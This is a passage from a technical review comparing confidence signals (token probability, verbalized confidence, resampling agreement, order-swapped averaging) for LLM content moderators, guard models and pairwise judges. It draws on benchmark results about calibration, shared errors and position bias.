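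Reinforcement learning also narrows the distribution that answers are sampled from. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the entropy (spread) of the first token's distribution fell steadily during training. A narrower distribution makes resampled answers agree more often, whether or not accuracy improves. Developers can try to counter this with training methods like the one in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), which rewards sampled answers for a combination of correctness and consistency with the other samples.

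### Token probability after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning damages token probability as well. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of the training from that of the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. They measured ECE on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, using the probabilities of the option letters:

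| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned, no template | Instruction-tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, the training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7. The template raised them by another 2.7 and 1.1 points. The increase in ECE varies a lot between models, so an operator can't correct for it with one standard adjustment.

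A second effect of the chat format is that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as the assistant's own message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. P(True) was 15.8 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's message than when it was in the user's, and the percentages that models wrote out were 18.1 points higher. This fits with what *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found, that five instruction-tuned models had much lower output entropy in the assistant's turns than in the user's.

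Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the answer into the user's message before asking for confidence, which lowered ECE for P(True) by 9.8 points on average. An operator could do the same with a judge's verdict, but the benefit may be smaller because of how the experiment was designed. It asked about all four options for each question, and three of them were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration.

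### Does agreement hold up better?

Results from a large benchmark of scientific questions appear to contradict part of Nakkiran and colleagues' account. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) first measured the probabilities that up to 20 models assigned to answer letters. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter whether they were right or wrong, though Mistral's did not. Reasoning models differed by developer. In gpt-oss and Magistral, the probability was concentrated on one letter, but it stayed spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose reasoning went through several options before choosing.

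The researchers then collected 685,000 long responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models, with ten samples per prompt. They report that agreement on the final answer was well calibrated, while P(True) and verbalized confidence showed little relation to correctness in most models. According to the theory above, both the tuning and the reasoning could have broken the calibration of agreement.

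Some of the conflict probably comes from scoring. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked about each option separately and scored each "correct" or "incorrect" verdict. If a model picks the same option on every run and is right on 52% of four-option questions, 76% of its unanimous verdicts are right. This is because on each question it gets wrong, it accepts one wrong option and rejects the right one, but correctly rejects the other two. The paper's summary measure, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, is also lenient. A model whose accuracy rose linearly with confidence from 40% to 60% would get a perfect 1 despite being badly overconfident at the top.

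The benchmark is therefore good evidence that agreement keeps more information than token probability after instruction tuning, but weaker evidence that 90% agreement means 90% accuracy. Similarly, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that agreement tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but does not treat agreement as a probability of being correct.

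Agreement has this advantage only when the model writes something before its answer. With a one-token verdict, agreement only estimates the token probability, so it collapses when the token probability does.

### Ding's audit of agreement

Ding tested agreement as an operator would use it, as a score for deciding which answers to trust. Using the gpt-4.1 family, 53 participants in a graduate course each compared two models or two prompts. They drew 50 samples per case at temperature 1, for a total of 265,000. The questions came from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science with four options) and AIME (competition maths with whole-number answers from 0 to 999). Several participants usually tested the same question, each with their own prompts.

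The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across the twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. All twelve correlations were reliably above zero, but none was strong. The GPQA results show how the signal fails:

| Model and prompt | Majority answer right | Rank correlation | ECE | Entries with agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those |
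|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano, direct | 40% | 0.21 | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, direct | 52% | 0.26 | 0.30 | 59% | 39% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, with reasoning | 58% | 0.38 | 0.22 | 59% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, direct (compared with gpt-4.1) | 52% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 62% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1, direct | 48% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 77% | 48% |

The largest model, gpt-4.1, agreed with itself most but was no more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini. Its agreement was 0.8 or more on 77% of entries, and 48% of those were wrong (95% interval 40% to 56%). An operator who accepted only these entries would raise accuracy from 48% to 52%, so high agreement was almost no reason to trust an answer. Low agreement was still a useful warning, because the figures imply that the remaining entries were right about a third of the time.

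Ding also simulated sending low-agreement questions to a larger model. At best, this reached 36% accuracy, compared with 40% when using gpt-4.1-mini for every question, because the hard questions went to a model that was more consistent but no more accurate.

Many confident errors persisted when the prompt changed. On 28% of the GPQA questions given to gpt-4.1, every runner who tried the question got high agreement on a wrong answer. Some of the agreement reflected the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority choice remained the same answer on only 35% of them. The intervals for the two accuracies overlap, but a preference for certain letters would produce this kind of agreement regardless of content. A pairwise judge that favours whichever answer comes first has the same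 problem.

The audit's runners didn't record exact model versions and may have shared code, and some GPQA answer keys look wrong. Ding repeated the main comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions and 20 samples each. Mean agreement was 0.89 for gpt-4.1 and 0.82 for gpt-4.1-mini, and both models were right 48% of the time, which supports the main finding. The sample was too small to confirm the differences in ECE and correlation.

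Ding then compared agreement with two other signals on 50 GPQA questions, using gpt-4.1-mini:

| Signal | Rank correlation with correctness (95% interval) | AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.21 (−0.10 to 0.49) | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) | 0.41 | 0.39 |

These intervals are far too wide to rank the signals. Verbalized confidence has the best AURC, but Ding could extract a figure for only 39 of the 50 questions, and those may have been easier. P(True) also differs from the probability of the answer letter, so the experiment doesn't show how agreement compares with the token probability a judge would normally provide.

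A smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models found a similar pattern. On 48 GPQA questions sampled ten times each, Claude Opus 4.7 had agreement of 0.8 or more on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers, and its correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.44 for Opus. Sonnet also got about two more questions right overall. Ding couldn't control the sampling temperature or turn off the models' internal reasoning, so the figures aren't comparable with those for gpt-4.1.

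### Reasoning-trained and newer models

Ding's main audit did not cover models trained to reason. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, partly filled this gap by testing two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Althoubi drew eight answers per question and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. On GPQA, for example, it rose from 65% to 77% for the 8B model. Differences in training can't explain the increase, because both modes use the same weights. The increase remained when Althoubi looked only at questions that each mode often got wrong.

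Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. An operator who switches reasoning on should therefore expect fewer wrong answers, but the ones that remain are harder to find by looking for disagreement. Token probability wasn't a dependable substitute, because in the 8B model a higher probability for the answer predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

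The gpt-4.1 models date from April 2025 and are well behind today's best. Calibration can also change quickly between releases. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ECE was 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. Ding's error rates therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to current models.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two newer models on 99 trivia questions. They measured agreement as the share of three extra samples that matched the original answer:

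| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 | ECE, DeepSeek Flash | ECE, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.064 | 0.144 |
| P(True) | 0.920 | 0.959 | 0.133 | 0.075 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.956 | 0.937 | 0.029 | 0.048 |

Agreement was the worst signal for ranking answers in both models. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors had the support of all three extra samples. An error with full support can at best tie with a correct answer, and a tie counts as half, so agreement's AUROC could not have exceeded (5 + 4 × 0.5)/9 = 0.78. Those four errors therefore account for nearly all of the shortfall, and more samples would help only if some of them disagreed. Sonnet had two such errors out of eight, which caps its AUROC at 0.875. With so few errors, one or two different answers could change the results considerably. The questions were also easy, with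 both models above 90% accuracy, so this test is weak evidence of how agreement would do on hard ones.

### Errors shared across providers

Asking a model from another company may not catch a unanimous error, because both models can choose the same wrong answer. Ding checked this on 46 GPQA questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-4.1 were both wrong on 15 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10, while each model's general preference for certain letters would produce about 5 matches. Sonnet matched gpt-4.1 on 10 of 14 shared errors. Opus matched it on 6 of 12, which could be chance. All four models missed six of the questions, though faulty answer keys may explain some of these.

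Larger comparisons also found that different models often make the same mistakes. If two models both miss a four-option question and pick their wrong answers at random, they will match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a substantially higher rate, especially between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors could have caused this gap, but so could weak models in the vote.

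These rates look much worse than the 9.6% overlap Tan and colleagues found between Llama and Qwen, but the denominators differ. Tan and colleagues counted all the questions Qwen consistently got wrong, including those Llama answered correctly, while the other studies count only questions both models missed. For a safety verdict with only two possible labels, two judges that are wrong on the same item always give the same label, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong on the same item.

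Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two judges accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims ($p_1=p_2=0.2$) and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of them. This rises to 9.8% at $\rho=0.36$, the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families using one type of classifier on internal activations, and to 8.2% at 0.26, their average across families. Keeping $\rho$ at 0.36 but lowering one judge's error rate from 20% to 15% would help as much as that drop in correlation. In their data, choosing the second model from another family reduced joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9% with that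 classifier, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The second judge's accuracy therefore deserves at least as much attention as its model family.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels, by giving both models a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, for instance that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. An operator could ask two judges whether a message is a threat and, separately, whether it is harmless. The check misses cases where both judges consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because this looks the same as agreement on the right answer.

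## Content moderators: a direct comparison on the same items

Safety-Flag, Hu's moderation benchmark, records token probability, verbalized confidence and resampling agreement for the same items, so the three can be compared directly. It has about 1,400 items, with 198 to 200 from each of seven existing safety benchmarks, and about half of the items from each are harmful. They include jailbreak attempts, toxic statements about groups, descriptions of immoral acts, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

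Hu gave every item to six open general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model had to answer with a letter, (A) to flag the content or (B) not to, and then give a confidence from 1 to 10. Hu took each model's most probable verdict and renormalised the probabilities of the two letters. To measure agreement, Hu had each model generate five responses per item. Four guard models judged the same items except those about immoral acts, which their safety policies don't cover.

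Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks, and their labels mostly matched the key on every benchmark except Aegis. On Aegis, the scores imply that each model disagreed with the key on four or five of the 25 items, although the two models disagreed with each other on only one. When the key is wrong, a moderator that gives the correct answer with high confidence is scored as making a high-confidence error.

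### Agreement ranked errors barely better than chance

The table gives AURC for each signal. If the verdicts were in random order, the expected AURC would equal the error rate, so the first column is the baseline.

| Model | Error rate | AURC, token probability | AURC, verbalized confidence | AURC, agreement over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
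| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

Token probability had the lowest AURC for every model, 24% to 65% below the baseline. Agreement's AURC was only 6% to 15% below the baseline. Agreement was the worst signal for five models and practically tied with verbalized confidence for OLMo.

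Token probability would also help a review team more with some models than with others. If people reviewed the half of the items with the lowest token probability, the error rate on the other half would be 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 13.6% for all its verdicts. For OLMo, it would fall only from 32.2% to 24.7%. OLMo's rate would fall to 19.3% if people instead reviewed the least confident half of each benchmark, which suggests that its confidence isn't comparable across types of content.

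Agreement did badly largely because these models' token probabilities are so close to 1 that five votes are often unanimous even on doubtful items. To correct Qwen2.5-32B's overconfidence, Hu fitted a temperature of 5.9. A corrected confidence of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so the log-odds before correction were 5.9 × 1.39 = 8.2, a raw probability of 0.9997. The next table applies the same calculation to three models and gives the chance that five runs at a sampling temperature of 1 include at least one dissenting verdict.

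| Model | Fitted temperature | Corrected confidence 60% | Corrected confidence 70% | Corrected confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 76% | 38% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 35% | 3.3% | 0.14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 12% | 0.24% | 0.002% |

When Qwen2.5-32B has a one in five chance of being wrong about an item, its five votes are almost always unanimous, so the item gets the same agreement score as items the model is nearly certain to get right. Token probability still separates them, because the first item's 0.9997 is lower than the others' 0.99999.

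Ties explain less of OLMo's result, since its votes should vary more. Its token probability also ranked errors poorly, so even a precise estimate of that probability would not have helped much. Sampling at a temperature below 1 would have made dissenting votes rarer for every model. Hu also reports that error rates hardly changed across three random seeds, but each verdict in those runs was the most probable letter, so the runs don't measure how much sampled verdicts vary.

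This is good evidence about small open models that give a binary verdict without reasoning first, but weak evidence about anything else. Hu used only five samples, all the items were in English, and the six models are at least two years old. The ranking of the signals can differ on other tasks. For example, an earlier comparison by Xiong and colleagues (2024), listed by Kim and Kang, found that agreement did better than verbalized confidence.

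Hu also tested a reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B, measuring its token probability after the reasoning. Its AURC was 0.121, compared with 0.300 for the original Llama, but its error rate was also far lower, at 18.5%. Both AURCs are about 35% below their baselines, so most of the improvement probably came from better verdicts. Hu did not measure this model's agreement, which reasoning might have affected most.

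Work on labelling social-science data also supports token probability when only one model is available. *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification* (2024) found that the gap between the two highest log probabilities was effective for identifying mislabelled texts. Combining confidence scores in an ensemble worked better.

### The best ranking came with the worst calibration

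Averaged over the six models, confidence was 94% and accuracy 74%, according to Hu. Token probability was therefore the best signal for choosing which items to review, but the worse of the two calibrated signals in the comparison if taken at face value:

| Model | ECE, verbalized confidence | ECE, token probability | ECE, token probability after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.038 |
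| Gemma-2-9B | 0.105 | 0.168 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.086 | 0.195 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.166 | 0.197 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.040 | 0.127 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.189 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

Hu fitted one temperature per model on a random half of the items, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. After scaling, token probability was better calibrated than verbalized confidence for every model except OLMo. The calibration advantage of verbalized confidence therefore mainly helps operators without labelled data. Those with several hundred labelled items can correct the token probability and keep its better ranking. They could also recalibrate verbalized confidence, but Hu did not test this. Hu also reports no ECE for agreement.

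A moderator with a low ECE can still be unsafe to use. OLMo had nearly the lowest ECE for token probability, yet it missed 54% of harmful items. One of them was a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Llama missed only 8% but flagged 85% of harmless items, including a post about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. Its ECE was 0.368 overall, but 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones.

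The difference also makes a fitted temperature less reliable in deployment, because half of Safety-Flag's items are harmful and most platforms see a much smaller share. If 5% of messages were harmful and the error rates on harmful and harmless messages stayed the same, Llama would be right on 19% of messages instead of 54%, and OLMo on 88% instead of 68%. A temperature fitted on the balanced items would therefore leave Llama badly overconfident and OLMo underconfident. An operator should fit the temperature on a labelled sample with a realistic share of harmful content.

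### Swapping the option letters

Hu also tested whether the models' errors depended on which letter meant "flag". Four models judged items from three benchmarks twice, first with (A) for flag and then with (B). In four of the twelve combinations, the model went from mostly one kind of error to mostly the other:

| Model and benchmark | False alarms / misses, (A) means flag | False alarms / misses, (B) means flag |
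|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B, WildGuard | 25% / 12% | 6% / 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B, WildGuard | 5% / 33% | 31% / 9% |

In these cases Gemma favoured (A) and OLMo favoured (B), whatever the letters meant. Llama erred in the same direction throughout, but its false alarm rate on the harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 97% to 33% when the flagging option moved from (A) to (B), so much of its apparent caution was a preference for the first letter. Rewording the instructions had less effect and changed the direction of error in only one combination.

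Neither signal reveals this bias in a fixed prompt, because the preference for a letter affects every run in the same way. Running the prompt once with each letter order would expose it. If the preference adds a constant $b$ to the log-odds of (A), and $s$ is the log-odds of flagging based on the content alone, the two runs give $s+b$ and $s-b$, which average to $s$. This takes two calls instead of five. Hu did not test this averaging, and it would remove only part of the bias if the bias differed between the two prompts.

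Developers can also use variation in format during training. *UniGuard* (2026) trains a guard model on the same case in several formats. For each format, it computes the average probability that the model gives the correct label in the other formats, and trains the model's confidence toward that average. A model that gets a case right in one format and wrong in the others learns to be less confident about it. The training penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, because an operator can send underconfident verdicts to a person. A single token probability then carries some of the information an operator would otherwise get by running several prompts.

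### Guard models and confident errors

The guard models in Safety-Flag were better calibrated than the general-purpose models, with ECEs from 0.076 to 0.178 compared with an average of 0.205. They also raised fewer false alarms, but two of them missed far more harmful content. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%, and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%. Hu's comparison of confidence signals didn't include the guards, so it doesn't show whether agreement would rank their errors any better.

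An average like ECE can hide the errors that matter most in moderation, the confident ones that no threshold would send to review. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports an overconfident error rate, the share of all items that a guard gets wrong with confidence above 90%. Qwen3Guard was the best of 13 guards at ranking harmful content above harmless content, but its overconfident error rate was substantially higher than that of LLaDA-Guard, which the researchers built.

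The negative log-likelihood (NLL) also shows this problem. An error made with 90% confidence adds 2.3 to the total before averaging, and one made with 99.99% confidence adds 9.2. The table gives averages over seven test sets, with Hu's ECE for comparison.

| Guard model | ECE, Lek and colleagues | NLL, Lek and colleagues | ECE, Hu |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.33 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.47 | 0.155 |
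| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.48 | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.119 | 0.40 | 0.178 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.50 | – |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 1.69 | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.48 | – |

NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's NLL is more than three times as high, so it must make some errors with almost complete confidence. The ranking of guards depends on the test items. Llama Guard 3 had a lower ECE than WildGuard in the study by Lek and colleagues but a higher one in Hu's. WildGuard had an advantage in Hu's study because its training data overlapped with one of the benchmarks.

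LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a message and measures how well it can fill them in, first with the label "safe" and then with the label "unsafe". It uses the difference between the two log-likelihoods, rather than the probability of a verdict token, as the log-odds that the message is unsafe. It does this for three random choices of hidden words per label and averages the results. This form of resampling averages graded scores instead of counting votes, so it avoids the ties that made agreement uninformative in Safety-Flag. Lek and colleagues found that using several random choices instead of one improved calibration, but the method needs six scoring passes per message, compared with one for an ordinary guard.

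The evidence that this method itself improves calibration is incomplete. Lek and colleagues found that it raised the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms and misses) from 0.79 to 0.86 compared with reading a verdict token from the same trained model, but they don't report ECE for the verdict token. The calibration advantage could therefore come partly from the base model or the training data. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, but it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven test sets. These averages also don't separate out jailbreak prompts, on which Liu and colleagues found guard models overconfident.

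### A confidence value separate from the option probabilities

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two newer moderation systems, Jev and Laya. Both read instructions in ordinary language but return a choice or a score directly instead of writing text. When choosing between options, they return the chosen option, a probability for each option, and a confidence value that is not simply the chosen option's probability.

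Mazzoni and Failla tested whether this value could be used to decide which verdicts to automate. In the results below, the systems also received five similar past decisions as examples. On the Reddit test set, the systems had the full list of community rules and had to identify which one, if any, a comment broke.

| System and test set | Accuracy, all verdicts | AUROC of confidence | Verdicts with confidence of 0.8 or more | Accuracy among those |
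|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Bluesky posts | 86.7% | 0.823 | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| Jev, offensive tweets | 73.5% | 0.718 | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| Jev, Reddit rules | 53.6% | 0.663 | 41.0% | 67.6% |
| Laya, Bluesky posts | 66.0% | 0.560 | 19.2% | 63.4% |

Jev's confidence was useful for selecting verdicts in all three tests, but it was not a reliable probability. On the Reddit rules, fewer than 70% of the verdicts with confidence of 0.8 or more were right. Laya's most confident verdicts about Bluesky posts were slightly less accurate than its verdicts overall, so automating only those would have been worse than picking verdicts at random. Recalibration would not fix this, because the problem is how Laya's confidence ranks the verdicts. In a separate test on six Reddit communities, Laya's average confidence was 7 to 21 percentage points below its accuracy, and its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.60.

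Mazzoni and Failla don't directly compare the separate confidence with the option probabilities, but their Brier scores allow a comparison for the Bluesky posts. With two options, scoring the probability of "unsafe" against the true label gives the same squared error as scoring the probability of the chosen option against whether the choice was right. On this measure, where lower is better, Jev's option probabilities scored 0.097 and its separate confidence 0.111, while Laya's scored 0.255 and 0.346. The option probabilities were the better signal for both systems, so an operator shouldn't prefer a field just because it is called "confidence".

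### Learning which verdicts to escalate

An operator can also train a second model to combine several signals. Bachar and colleagues trained a linear model to predict whether a moderator's verdict was correct. Its inputs included the top token probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, the entropy of the five most probable tokens, and the moderator's verbalized confidence. They also let the moderator answer that the evidence was insufficient or that the policy didn't cover the case, and used these answers as inputs. They left out agreement because they considered repeated sampling too expensive for a production system.

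The test used English texts from OpenAI's moderation dataset. For gpt-4o-mini, the learned model's AUROC for separating correct from wrong verdicts was 0.935, compared with 0.836 for the best single token-based signal. For gpt-4o, AUROC improved only from 0.905 to 0.906. Across the seven moderators, the learned model helped most where token probability was a relatively weak signal.

The reported scores for gpt-4o-mini imply the following counts for a test set of 900 verdicts, 150 of them wrong:

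| Escalation rule | Verdicts sent to a person | Errors caught | Correct verdicts sent unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 331 | 117 | 214 |
| Learned model | 148 | 105 | 43 |

The learned model caught slightly fewer errors with less than half as many reviews. Bachar and colleagues put its cost at $38, compared with $132 for the probability gap and $127 for trusting every verdict. These figures overstate the saving because their formula leaves out the cost of each caught error and then subtracts that cost again.

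The paper sets the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of a missed error. If each caught error counts only once, the learned model costs as much as about 140 missed errors, compared with 245 for the probability gap and 150 for never escalating. The learned model therefore saves about 7% compared with never escalating, not 70%. Escalation saves much more when missed errors are more costly relative to reviews. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a review, the same counts give totals of about 60 for the learned model, 66 for the probability gap and 150 for never escalating.

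On a second dataset, which had 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, AUROC rose from 0.840 to 0.887 for gpt-4o-mini but fell from 0.752 to 0.683 for gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Each test set contained only 45 errors, and the learned model had about 800 training examples, so some of this variation could be noise or overfitting.

Bachar and colleagues then removed each group of inputs in turn. For most moderators on the text dataset, removing the token probabilities raised the cost most. Removing verbalized confidence raised it by roughly 5% to 15%, so verbalized confidence added information that the token probabilities lacked. Having the moderators reason before answering made them more confident but did not improve their calibration. All the reported results come from direct answers.

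## Pairwise judges that answer with a single token

A pairwise judge reads a question and two answers and returns "A" or "B" for the better one. Developers use these verdicts to rank models and choose training data, for example by preferring a safe reply to a harmful one. Rerunning a one-token judge on the same prompt gives no information beyond its token probability, so something should change between runs, most easily the order of the answers.

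Judges have position bias, meaning they favour an answer because of where it appears. Badshah and colleagues note that the answer shown first tends to benefit. The moderators that preferred one option letter had a similar bias. Swapping two answers changes both their positions and their letters, so one swap tests for both biases.

### Averaging over both orders

SCOPE, the method that Badshah and colleagues developed for deciding which pairwise verdicts to accept, uses a score called Bidirectional Preference Entropy (BPE). The judge sees the pair twice. Let $p_1$ be the probability of "A" when answer 1 comes first, and $p_2$ the probability of "B" when answer 1 comes second. Both are probabilities of preferring answer 1. BPE averages them and takes the entropy:

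$$\bar p=\frac{p_1+p_2}{2},\qquad s=-\bigl[\bar p\ln\bar p+(1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\bigr]$$

Suppose the judge prefers answer 1 with probability 0.95 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, so it picks whichever answer comes first in both orders. The average is 0.675, so the verdict is still answer 1, but with less confidence than the first order alone would have given. The entropy of the averaged probability is 0.63, close to the maximum of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, compared with 0.20 for the first order alone.

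Ranking by entropy gives the same order as ranking by the larger of $\bar p$ and $1-\bar p$, because entropy always falls as that value rises. Any improvement therefore comes from the averaging. A judge that gave 0.675 in both orders would get the same score, so an operator can't tell from BPE whether the pair is close or the judge is biased.

An operator could instead average the log-odds, as suggested above for letter bias, which gives 0.78 in the example. Averaging probabilities has the practical advantage of keeping confidence below 0.75 when the verdict flips between orders, since one of the two probabilities is below 0.5 and the other is at most 1. Averaging log-odds has no such cap, so probabilities of 0.999 and 0.40 would give 0.96, and an operator with a threshold of 0.9 would accept a verdict that the judge reversed when the answers changed places.

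### How the signals ranked errors

Badshah and colleagues tested four open judges on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks of human preferences, leaving out ties. They removed the request for an explanation from the prompt and renormalised the probabilities of the two letters. They compared BPE with three other signals that matter here:

- Single-order probability is the probability of the chosen letter in one run.
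- Swap-and-vote takes one letter from each order and uses only whether the two runs chose the same answer.
- Simulated annotators are the form of bootstrap agreement described earlier, with five votes from different worked examples.

The researchers ran simulated annotators only with the two smaller Qwen2.5 judges because of the cost. The table gives AUROC for those judges.

| Judge and benchmark | Single-order probability | BPE | Swap-and-vote | Simulated annotators |
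|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MT-Bench | 0.658 | 0.685 | 0.656 | 0.594 |
| 7B, RewardBench | 0.727 | 0.744 | 0.673 | 0.689 |
| 7B, Chatbot Arena | 0.709 | 0.711 | 0.695 | 0.646 |
| 14B, MT-Bench | 0.704 | 0.777 | 0.679 | 0.600 |
| 14B, RewardBench | 0.739 | 0.809 | 0.704 | 0.627 |
| 14B, Chatbot Arena | 0.697 | 0.744 | 0.680 | 0.608 |

BPE had the highest AUROC in every row. Its gain over single-order probability was 0.047 to 0.073 for the 14B judge and at most 0.027 for the others, including under 0.01 for Llama 3.1 70B. Calibration improved more consistently, with ECE falling in all twelve combinations of judge and benchmark, for example from 0.239 to 0.143 for the 7B judge on MT-Bench. Verbalized confidence had a lower ECE than BPE in seven of the twelve, but its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.50, so it was useless for choosing which verdicts to check.

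Two votes from different orders ranked errors better than five votes from different examples in five of the six rows, so what changes between runs seems to matter more than the number of runs. Both kinds of vote still lost information contained in the probabilities. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) found the same loss with panels of 5 to 17 different models. The entropy of the panel's average probability ranked errors better than the entropy of its votes on all five benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, for example, the AUROC was 0.674 for the average probability and 0.625 for the votes.

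How much the second order helps depends on the judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, the system from the moderation tests that returns option probabilities without writing text, on 1,850 pairs in both orders. Its verdict flipped on 95 pairs, and its confidence was 0.9 or more on only 3 of those. For a judge like this, one reading already gives low confidence to most order-sensitive pairs. The probabilities were less useful when the wrong answer was more elaborately written (AUROC 0.76) than when the styles matched (0.84). Swapping the order doesn't correct for a style preference, because each answer keeps its style in either position.

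### The safety data

One of the additional tests by Badshah and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences between harmful and safe responses, and there the advantage in ranking disappeared:

| Signal | AUROC, 7B | AUROC, 14B | ECE, 7B | ECE, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-order probability | 0.671 | 0.688 | 0.268 | 0.261 |
| BPE | 0.648 | 0.689 | 0.136 | 0.150 |
| Swap-and-vote | 0.641 | 0.684 | 0.194 | 0.210 |
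| Verbalized confidence | 0.547 | 0.582 | 0.149 | 0.084 |

Single-order probability had a higher AUROC than BPE for the 7B judge and practically tied with it for the 14B judge. The AUROCs aren't quite comparable, because using both orders also changed some verdicts and raised the 7B judge's accuracy from 67.2% to 70.6%. If using both orders mostly corrected errors that already had low confidence, the remaining errors would be harder to rank. An operator judging safety pairs could still prefer BPE for its accuracy and calibration, but this test gives no reason to expect BPE to rank verdicts better.

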